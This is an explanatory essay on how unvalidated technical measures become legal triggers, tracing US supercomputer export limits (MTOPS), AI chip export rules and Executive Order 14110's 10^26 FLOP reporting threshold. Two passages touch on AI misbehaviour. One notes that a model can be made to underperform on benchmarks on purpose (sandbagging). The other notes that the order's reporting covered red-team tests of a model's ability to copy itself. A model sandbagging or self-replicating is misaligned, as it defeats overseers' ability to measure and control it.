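# Premature codification of technical measures in AI law and developer safety policies

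## How a technical measure becomes a legal trigger

AI laws and AI companies' own safety policies usually reserve their heavier duties, such as safety testing or reporting to a government, for a small group of powerful models. They usually identify these models with a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Such rules are common outside AI. A US bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as systemically important and faces closer supervision from the Federal Reserve. US law limits the lead in children's products to 100 parts per million.

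A limit on lead targets the danger more or less directly, because lead is itself the poison. Legislators have no such direct measure for the dangers they fear from AI, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. They use a proxy instead, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. The most common proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

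Premature codification is what happens when a proxy of this kind enters a binding rule too early and stays too long. It has three parts:

1. A legislature, regulator or company adopts a technical measure as the trigger for a duty.
2. At that point nobody has validated the measure, meaning that nobody has shown that it tracks the risk in the range where the threshold lies.
3. The rule stays in force after the measure has stopped tracking the risk, or after it has become clear that it never did.

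All three conditions have to be present. If a regulator adopts a number on an educated guess and replaces it a year later, the provisional rule has worked as intended. The range the evidence covers also matters. Evidence that larger models were more capable up to some size is weak evidence about models ten times larger, and a threshold above every existing model, as the US figure of 10^26 FLOP was in 2023, cannot have direct evidence behind it.

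David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can predict its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive. On this account, early regulators always work with poor information. The rules they write then become entrenched too. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) finds that this hardening, which lawyers call ossification, is a particular problem for laws written as rules rather than standards. "Drive no faster than 100 km/h" is a rule; "drive with reasonable care" is a standard, which a court can adapt to new cars and roads without new legislation. A compute threshold is about as pure a rule as one can write. How long it stays in force after its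 evidence is out of date depends partly on whether the text provides for revision or expiry.

### Why drafters want a number

Drafters could instead write a standard that covers, for example, any model that poses a serious risk to public safety. One reason they don't is legal certainty. Heim and Koessler (2024), whose *Training Compute Thresholds* is the fullest defence of compute as a trigger, point out that developers can plainly see whether the law covers them when the trigger is an easily measured quantity.

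Another advantage of training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. Tests of the model have to wait until it exists, and user counts until it is released. A trigger that applies only at release is too late for a rule that requires developers to guard a model against theft during training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (not the Heim and Koessler paper with the same main title), Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that developers typically know that a model will cross a compute threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins.

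Outsiders can also check how much computing a developer has used. A cloud company that rents out the chips can see the rough amount without seeing the model's design or training data. The alternative is to trust the developer. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning that when companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it does not.

Compute also indicates how much a training run costs. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26, on what they call an optimistic assumption about prices. A high threshold therefore spares universities and small firms. This protection weakens over time, though, because the amount of computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips had been doubling about every two years.

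These are good reasons for choosing a measurable quantity, but they are not evidence that the quantity tracks risk. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the quantities most closely related to risk tend to be the hardest to measure.

### Counting training compute

The three kinds of measure used in laws and company policies are training compute, benchmark scores and evaluation results, and only compute has a formula.

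A language model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, each about the length of a short word. To process one token, the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter in use, so two operations. It then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again, four operations. That makes six per parameter per token:

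training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model makes a convenient example because Meta published the inputs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues, which accounts for the length of the training texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more. The model's training compute is therefore nearly four times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 but well below 10^26. By the simpler formula, the model passed the EU threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, just over a quarter of the way through training.

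One can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they achieved. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference is small compared with the factor of ten between thresholds, but it might matter a lot to a developer just under one.

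The formula counts only active parameters, and some models, known as mixtures of experts, use a fraction of their parameters on any one token. A model with Llama's total size and training data that used a tenth of its parameters at a time would take 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and fall below the EU threshold, though the calculation is no basis for concluding that it would be a tenth as dangerous.

Experts also disagree about which operations to count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, because later tuning usually added around 1%. A year later Erben and colleagues, including Heim, proposed counting all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, along with work that only makes sense for that model. In the meantime the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute for its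 R1 model on the later phase, a shift that Erben and colleagues say they would probably not have foreseen a year before. The choice of what to count can greatly change the total. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that learned from games against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so leaving out the self-play would shrink its total several hundredfold.

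Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and connect the two in three steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, its error in predicting text, and researchers have measured that relationship closely enough to speak of scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each step is a correlation, and imperfect correlations weaken when chained. If each of the three were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5. These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation between capability and risk.

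### Benchmark scores and evaluation results

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Benchmarks measure capability more directly than compute does, but scores depend on how the tester words the questions, and a developer can train a model to do well or badly on them. A benchmark also does not always measure what its name suggests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a systematic study by Ren and colleagues, which found that many benchmarks for harmlessness mainly reflect a model's general ability. A legal trigger based on one of those benchmarks would, from the start, mainly measure general ability instead of harmlessness.

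Evaluation includes benchmarks and also red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for a particular dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in software. Under their safety policies, companies use evaluation results to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. These results relate most directly to the actual concern, but they are the hardest to standardise. A tester who fails to get a dangerous answer from a model has not shown that the model cannot give one, because a better prompt might have worked. The evaluation method is also often left unspecified. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that regulators increasingly rely on evaluation while saying little about how to do it, and cites the EU AI Act as deliberately vague on this point. This vagueness avoids writing a bad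 test into law, but it also means that two honest testers can reach opposite results on the same model.

### Four ways a threshold can fail

Critics of thresholds often fail to distinguish between several problems that need different remedies. The measure may never have tracked the risk, or the technology may have changed since the threshold was set. Developers may have designed their systems to avoid crossing the threshold, or nobody may have decided what it was for.

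A measure that never tracked the risk needs to be replaced, because adjusting the threshold will not fix it. Compute thresholds for specialised biological models may be an example. Heim and Koessler found limited research on scaling laws for such tools, and data quality matters much more to their abilities than it does for general models. A compute threshold for these models therefore had little evidence behind it, though this does not prove that compute is uninformative in biology.

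The best-documented failure is that the technology changes while the compute threshold stays fixed, and this happens in two ways. First, better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold. Erben and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. A score of 80% once took a model of about 34 billion parameters, but researchers later raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45% to 68% using about 2% of its original training compute. Second, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains, a developer can let a trained model use more compute on each answer, which may make a model below a training threshold as capable as those above it. According to the same paper, a model of GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times the usual amount.

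A fixed compute threshold covers more and more models that are no longer remarkable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. The same threshold can miss risky models below it and still cover more models than a regulator can handle.

The third failure is the one Goodhart's law describes. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. A threshold gives everyone near it a reason to find the easiest way to stay under it. Benchmarks are easy to game because a developer can make a model underperform on purpose, a practice called sandbagging. Compute is harder to game because, with a given algorithm, a developer who cuts compute also cuts capability. This is Heim and Koessler's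 main reply to the objection. Developers could still exploit the definition of compute, however. Erben and colleagues warn that each rule about what counts will reward designs that comply only on paper, such as combining several models so that much of their compute is left out of the total. They had seen no evidence that developers would do this on any scale, so for compute the third failure was still mostly a prediction.

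An unsettled purpose is harder to spot, because the threshold can appear to be working. Erben and colleagues ask whether a compute threshold should identify the most advanced models of the day or every model above a given level of capability. The first aim requires raising the threshold as training runs grow, and the second requires lowering it as algorithms improve. Suppose that the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, as they had been doing, and that algorithms become twice as efficient each year, a round figure chosen for illustration. After two years, a 10^25 threshold that follows the frontier should stand at 1.6 × 10^26, and one that follows a fixed capability at 2.5 × 10^24, a 64-fold difference. Measurement cannot determine which is correct, so a regulator with full power to update the threshold would still not know whether to raise or lower it.

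### Screening and deciding

These failures matter more or less depending on what happens to a model that crosses the threshold. A screening threshold only selects models for a closer look, while a deciding threshold determines what a developer may do with a model or which safeguards it must have. Environmental regulators use the two in sequence. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then studies the site in depth.

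Heim and Koessler conclude from such cases that the cruder a proxy is, the lighter and more reversible the duties it triggers should be. They would use compute as a first filter, let evaluations determine the safeguards, and allow developers to drop precautions that prove unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats compute, capability and risk thresholds as tools with separate functions that cannot substitute for one another. Casper and colleagues make a related distinction between regulating process and regulating substance. They object to postponing transparency rules for lack of evidence, since those rules would help produce it. If they are right, an unvalidated measure is a much smaller problem in a reporting rule than in a ban.

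Screening still carries risk. If a harmless model falls above the threshold, its developer does some unnecessary testing and paperwork, and the error comes to light. A dangerous model below the threshold never gets the scrutiny that would reveal the error, so a regulator who relies on the screen alone will see few signs that it has become less accurate. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker had argued that small models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues reply that the EU AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. That reply holds only if someone is examining the models below the threshold.

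## US export limits on computers and AI chips

The United States was regulating computers by their calculating speed about thirty years before any AI law used training compute as a trigger. In 1991 the Commerce Department began using a speed rating to decide which computers needed an export licence. Congress wrote one value of that rating into a statute in 1997, and in 2006 the department dropped the rating because it could not keep pace with the technology. Since 2022 the department has used similar numbers to limit exports of AI chips. The older limits have been replaced, so their history can be studied from beginning to end.

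Fast computers help engineers simulate nuclear explosions and design submarines and aircraft. US officials wanted to keep such computers out of weapons programmes in countries such as Russia and China without blocking ordinary sales, so they needed a way to tell which computers were militarily useful.

### One number for a whole computer

The rating's full name was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP). Its unit was the MTOPS, one million theoretical operations per second, so it measured speed, whereas training compute is a total. "Theoretical" meant that the manufacturer worked the figure out from the design without running a program. For a single processor the calculation was roughly:

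rating = millions of operations per second × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

The word length is the number of binary digits in each number the processor handles. The formula counted an operation on 64-bit numbers, which most scientific simulation uses, in full, and one on 32-bit numbers as two-thirds of an operation. It combined the processors' ratings for a machine with several processors. Congress's audit office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cautioned in *Export Controls*, a 1998 report, that a higher rating meant more raw speed but did not indicate a machine's actual performance on a given application.

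The exact limit hardly mattered at first, because almost any number between the ratings of personal computers and supercomputers would have covered the same few machines. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report written for Congress, the world had only a few supercomputers before the 1990s. American firms made almost all of them, and the machines rated in the low hundreds of MTOPS. The Commerce Department set its limit at 195 MTOPS in 1992, when a personal computer with an Intel 386 chip rated about 6.

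Computer speed was only loosely linked to the ability to build weapons, which also required other things that were often scarcer. As McLoughlin and Fergusson point out, the designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules. The F-22, then the most advanced US fighter, was designed on a 958 MTOPS Cray supercomputer, which had about a quarter of the power of the multi-processor Pentium chips on sale a few years later. To simulate a nuclear explosion well, a country also needs data from real tests, which few countries have.

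In January 1996 the department sorted countries into four tiers by how much they worried US officials. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military buyers could get computers of up to 2,000. There was little evidence for these limits. Defense Department officials later told GAO that nobody had assessed in 1995 how exports at those levels would affect national security. In a 1995 study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments, Seymour Goodman and two colleagues had concluded that changes in computing made MTOPS a poor benchmark for export control. They recommended limits based on militarily important applications.

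### Congress writes 2,000 MTOPS into statute

The 1996 rules left exporters to judge whether a customer was military. In 1997 it emerged that Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user had obtained American computers without a licence. One Russian laboratory had 16 IBM machines, and the US government spent two years negotiating their removal. Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998. President Clinton signed it on 18 November 1997 after twice threatening a veto, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997).

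Section 1211 of the act, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Export Approvals for High Performance Computers*, set up a procedure for any computer above 2,000 MTOPS bound for a Tier 3 country:

1. The exporter notified the Commerce Department, which had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.
2. If any of these agencies, or Commerce itself, objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.
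3. If nobody objected, the exporter could ship the computer.

The 2,000 MTOPS level was a fairly light screening threshold, and it was much harder to change than to apply. The President could set a new level, but it took effect only 180 days after he sent Congress a report justifying it. The report had to cover whether other countries already sold computers at that level, every militarily significant use for them, and how those uses would affect US security. Nobody had produced such evidence for the 2,000 MTOPS level itself.

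In July 1999 the administration decided that computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less were too widely available to control. The Commerce Department's export office (the Bureau of Export Administration, renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2002) put the decision into effect in *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999). It raised the civilian licence limit from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS immediately, because that limit was set by its own regulation. The notice level was set by statute, and the statutory waiting period kept it at 2,000 MTOPS until 23 January 2000. For almost six months, exporters therefore still had to notify the government of sales of computers between 2,000 and 6,500 MTOPS, which it had already decided it could not control.

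Apple launched the Power Mac G4 on 31 August 1999, in the middle of this wait. The G4's processor could work on four 32-bit numbers at once. At 450 MHz, one multiplication and one addition on each number per cycle comes to 3,600 million operations a second, which the two-thirds weighting reduces to about 2,400 MTOPS. This rough calculation shows how a desktop computer for designers and home users could exceed a limit meant for weapons laboratories. In a television advertisement, Apple surrounded the machine with tanks and told viewers that the government had classified it as a weapon, although a civilian buyer in China could have one if no agency objected to the sale within ten days.

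The table gives the licence limits in MTOPS. From 1996, these are the limits for civilian buyers in Tier 3. The figures come from McLoughlin and Fergusson, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) and the export office's notices, including *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) and rules from the Bureau of Export Administration (2001) and the Federal Register (2002).

| In force from | Licence limit | Notice level under the 1998 act | Ordinary computers |
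|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | none | Intel 386 chip: about 6 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | none | – |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | none | – |
| February 1998 | 7,000 | 2,000 | – |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000, then 6,500 from 23 January 2000 | Power Mac G4: above 2,000 |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 | 6,500, then 12,500 from 14 August 2000 | Fastest mass-market chip: 3,000–4,000 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 12,500, then 28,000 from 26 February 2001 | Newest chip: 6,100; four-chip machine: about 24,000 |
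| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 from 20 March 2001 | Eight-chip machine: 26,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | Itanium chip: 6,500; 32-chip server: 190,000 |

The licence limit and the speed of an ordinary chip both rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. In both 1992 and 2002, the limit was about 30 times the rating of a common processor, though the comparison is loose because the 386 was already an old design in 1992. Without the increases, the 2,000 MTOPS limit would soon have covered every new desktop, since by 2004 these were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

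The lag put only a small burden on exporters for each notice they filed. The export office estimated in *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998) that a notice took 52.5 minutes to prepare and the follow-up report another 15. Exporters sent 390 computers above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries in the first reporting year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Report* (1999).

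The act also required officials to check on these computers after delivery. In January 2002, an assistant secretary of commerce testified that there was a backlog of about 700 inspections. Some were for computers no longer advanced enough to warrant export controls. By then, Congress had shortened the wait before a new notice level could take effect from 180 days to 60.

### What GAO found

In a December 2000 report, GAO called the control system ineffective and said that government experts and industry considered MTOPS "an outdated and invalid means" of deciding which computers needed a licence.

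The main problem was that the limits applied to individual machines, but users could link many ordinary computers into a cluster that worked as one. In May 1999 the Commerce Department's advisory committee reported that people were building clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy. Fifteen months later the President set the limit for a single machine at 28,000 MTOPS. GAO found that an Indian research centre on the US list of dangerous buyers was advertising its own cluster design.

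Clusters were laborious to run, performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines, and were poorly suited to problems that programmers could not split into parts. Limits on the few specialised machines that could solve such problems, a market of around 300 a year, might still have done some good. But MTOPS was poor at identifying those machines, because it depended almost entirely on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange it with other processors. In December 1997, a month after the act became law, a group of officials, company engineers and academics met and judged the rating still usable for single processors. They also found that it could be wrong by a factor of two, and advised re-examining any such measure every two years.

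GAO also found that officials chose the new limits by asking manufacturers what they expected to sell in the next six months. In 2000 manufacturers expected to sell an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS, so officials set the limit at 28,000. By then the limit marked the point above which the government believed it could still stop a sale. Its original purpose had been to mark the point at which a computer became useful for building weapons. The change may be sensible, since a licence requirement achieves little when the buyer can get the same machine elsewhere.

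The reports that Congress had demanded did not show how a computer's speed was related to the security risk it posed. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce departments had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on machines between 20,000 and 28,000. The President's report of August 2000 covered 22 applications and did not assess what any of them would mean for US security. The Defense Department replied that the military uses of computing were "almost ubiquitous" and that almost any computer could handle many of them. If so, there was no particular speed at which a computer became dangerous, and better reports would not have identified one.

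In *Computer Export Controls*, GAO had already criticised the July 1999 report. It made similar criticisms of the case for 190,000 MTOPS in *Export Controls* (2002) and of the next change in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). The higher limits still took effect, because the act required only a report and a waiting period, and Congress did not have to find the report adequate. The wait was meant to give Congress time to examine the evidence for a new limit, but the procedure did not reliably produce that evidence.

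### Replacing the rating

By early 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board (a panel that advises the Pentagon) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had all called for an end to MTOPS. In his last weeks in office, President Clinton supported ending the controls because they lacked a meaningful standard, but he kept them because the statute required it. In May 2003, the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the statute's requirements.

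According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, MTOPS also had defenders, who argued that everyone understood the rating, that officials could raise the limits as technology advanced, and that an imperfect benchmark was better than none. The alternatives had problems too. The advisory committee considered counting processors, but engineers could not agree on what a processor was. It also considered Linpack, a standard speed test, but industry representatives warned that designers would find ways around any test written into the rules, as Goodhart's law would predict.

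The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the formula in April 2006, more than ten years after Goodman's study. Its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) stated that the old formula "no longer meets national security objectives". Cheap processors had gained circuits for video and sound that performed many short-word operations at once, and counting these operations overstated a machine's scientific capability by up to a factor of two. The old formula also made little distinction between collections of ordinary chips and supercomputers built from vector processors, which apply one operation to a whole row of numbers.

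The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, ignores short-word operations and weights the rest:

adjusted peak performance = weight × peak speed on 64-bit numbers, summed over all processors

The measure multiplies a processor's peak speed, in trillions of floating-point operations per second, by a weight of 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other. The bureau set the limit at 0.75. A vector machine therefore reached the limit at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and an ordinary machine at 2.5 trillion, three times the speed.

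This measure had more evidence behind it than the old one. The Defense and Energy departments had run benchmark tests in 2004, and the weights roughly matched how the two types of machine performed on real applications. The tests supported the formula as a measure of useful scientific speed, but not as a measure of danger. The bureau also left the clustering problem unsolved. It set the limit high enough that clusters like those China had already built fell below it, and concentrated on the proprietary machines it could still control.

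Some of the old numbers survived the reform. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept a 6 MTOPS level for anti-terrorism controls, about the speed of Intel's 386 chip from 1985, and converted it to 0.00001 in the new unit. It also found a 500 MTOPS level in a rule on handling licence applications and admitted that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" it while raising the main limit. Section 1211 still referred to composite theoretical performance, with 2,000 MTOPS as the starting level. Presidents still had to report to Congress before the limit rose in 2012 and again in 2016, as the bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) record. The Wassenaar Arrangement is the group of about 40 states that coordinates such controls.

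### The AI chip limits

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it reached both a processing performance of 4,800 and a data transfer rate with other chips of 600 gigabytes per second. The department calculated processing performance by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, reached both thresholds. It does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes per second.

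The limit on links addressed a weakness that GAO had found in MTOPS. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, so a chip that communicates slowly is less useful however fast it calculates. But the rule covered only chips that exceeded both thresholds, so a manufacturer could avoid it by lowering either figure. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of its newer H100 with slower links. The rule allowed both chips, even though the H800's processing speed was more than three times the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers made up for some of the lost speed by writing software that moved data between chips while they were still calculating.

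In October 2023 the department dropped the link speed and set new thresholds, which took effect that November. A score of 4,800 on "total processing performance", essentially the old processing figure, was now enough by itself to put a chip under the main restriction. The department also added "performance density", which is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This was to stop companies from replacing one large chip with several small ones that together did the same work. A chip scoring 1,600 or more fell under the main restriction if its density was at least 5.92, and looser controls applied to some chips with lower densities.

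| Nvidia chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB per second) | Performance density | Covered in 2022? | Covered in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia told investors that the 2023 rule also affected the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games. As with the Power Mac, a consumer product had become fast enough to reach a limit meant for other kinds of hardware.

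Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was just below the new thresholds. It calculated at about 15% of the H100's speed but moved data to and from its memory faster. A trained model generating text often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating, so the H20 was much better at running models than its score suggested. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, but relented that summer. The criteria for the licence requirement included memory speed, which GAO had faulted MTOPS for omitting about 25 years earlier. In January 2026 a new rule allowed officials to consider sales to China case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which covered Nvidia's H200. This processing limit was more than four times the 2022 limit, mainly because the government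 had changed its mind about which sales to allow.

The department also tried to limit clusters directly. A January 2025 rule would have capped the total processing performance that many countries could import, usually at 790 million through 2027, the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. In May 2025, before companies had to comply with the rule's main provisions, the department announced that it would withdraw it.

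The department took a year to close the gap that the A800 had opened in the chip limits, compared with more than a decade to replace MTOPS, the measure used for supercomputers. The chip thresholds were in the department's own regulations, so it did not have to wait for Congress. Nvidia redesigned its chips faster than the department revised the rules, and each new measure gave its engineers an exact specification to design around.

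### Measuring a chip and measuring a model

A chip's speed is about as easy to measure as anything a regulator might want to limit. Two engineers using the same formula and the same design will get the same answer, even before the chip is made, and that answer won't change after the sale. Evaluations of what an AI model can do have none of these advantages, so officials who had this much trouble with hardware should expect more with capability thresholds.

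Two problems that weakened the export limits are less serious for rules based on training compute. The MTOPS limit applied to each machine separately, so buyers could get around it by clustering smaller machines. Training compute counts the work of every chip in a training run, so dividing the work among smaller machines does not reduce the total. The second problem was foreign supply. Officials kept raising the export limits partly because buyers could get similar computers elsewhere, in which case a licence requirement cost American firms sales without keeping the computers from anyone. A law that requires a developer to test its model can still be useful when a foreign competitor has a similar model.

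Changing the unit used in the export limits was harder than changing the number. Officials raised the civilian licence limit almost routinely, five times between August 1999 and March 2002. Replacing the unit took over ten years and required new benchmark tests, a new formula and the agreement of 40 governments. An AI law that lets a regulator raise or lower a FLOP figure, but not replace FLOP with a better measure, allows only the easier kind of revision.

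## The 2023 US executive order and the 10^26 figure

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, it introduced the first working example of a compute threshold. The order avoided the main fault of the supercomputer statute by letting the Commerce Department replace both the measure and the number without going back to Congress.

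### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies building or planning to build the most powerful general-purpose models. A company had to describe its training plans, say who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it protected them from theft, and share its red-teaming results. Until the government issued guidance on testing, those results had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software flaws, influence operations and the model's ability to copy itself. The order did not require companies to run these tests, but Heim and Koessler point out that a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible, so the reporting requirement still pushed companies towards testing.

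The order first described these models in words. They had broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters, and they were good, or could easily become good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. No company can tell before training whether a model will fit that description. The order therefore supplied technical conditions, which applied until Commerce wrote its own. They covered:

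- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster at the order's limit for clusters, running at peak speed, would reach the limit for general models, 10^26 operations, in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Meta got about 40% of peak speed from its chips when it trained Llama 3.1, and at that rate the run would take a month. Such a cluster needs about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips if one counts 16-bit operations. The order did not specify how many bits an operation uses, and the same chips do 8-bit operations twice as fast, so 50,000 would be enough if one counts those instead.

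The order also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers training a model that could help with cyberattacks. It again used 10^26 operations, on a cluster at the limit above, as the proxy for that ability. The same figure therefore served as the threshold for both general national security risk and hacking ability, though there was no evidence that the two begin at the same amount of compute.

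### Where the values came from

The order does not explain any of these values, and the administration published no derivation of them. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, had already offered 10^26 as an example of a simple way to define potentially dangerous models. It is unknown whether White House officials took the figure from that paper.

The 10^26 figure was also the first round number above the largest models of the day. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler say that the order's thresholds were meant for future models, and that by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a general model above 10^26. They explain that a regulator can set a threshold below, at, or above the frontier (the most advanced models of the day). Setting it above the frontier makes sense if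 officials think that no existing model is a serious worry but that the next one might be. On that reading, 10^26 marked the limit of what anyone had experience with and was not an estimate of where danger begins.

The biological limit is harder to defend. It was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because specialised biological tools need far less compute, about a hundredth as much as general models by one estimate that Heim and Koessler cite. Only one model was thought to have passed it by mid-2024. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, appeared less than a year later. Its 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion units of training DNA imply about 2 × 10^24 operations, over twenty times the limit. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data so that the model would be bad at working with them.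 This was probably their most important safety decision, but it has no effect on whether a model exceeds a limit based only on the number of operations.

### What Commerce did

The Commerce Department collected its first reports through a compulsory survey sent on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would notify the department every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months, and answer its questions within 30 days. The department expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year.

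The proposal improved the definitions but kept the main threshold. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and it excluded "sparsity", a method of skipping zeros that lets chipmakers advertise double the speed. It raised the network speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the condition that the machines sit in one data centre, as developers were learning to train models across several sites. It left biological models to a separate survey.

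For general models, Commerce kept 10^26, wrote that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", and invited comments on the figure. Omaar (2024) objected to compute thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished in November 2024.

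President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office (Lewis Brisbois, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, 2026). Commerce had held the power to revise the figure for almost 15 months and had not used it. This is weak evidence that it never would have, because no model had yet crossed the threshold and Commerce had little experience on which to base a revision. xAI's Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26, came out four weeks after the revocation.

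### From stopgap to standard

The 10^26 figure remained in another federal rule after the order was revoked. On 13 January 2025, a week before the revocation, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped many countries' chip imports. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also brought model weights under export control for the first time. The control applied to closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations.

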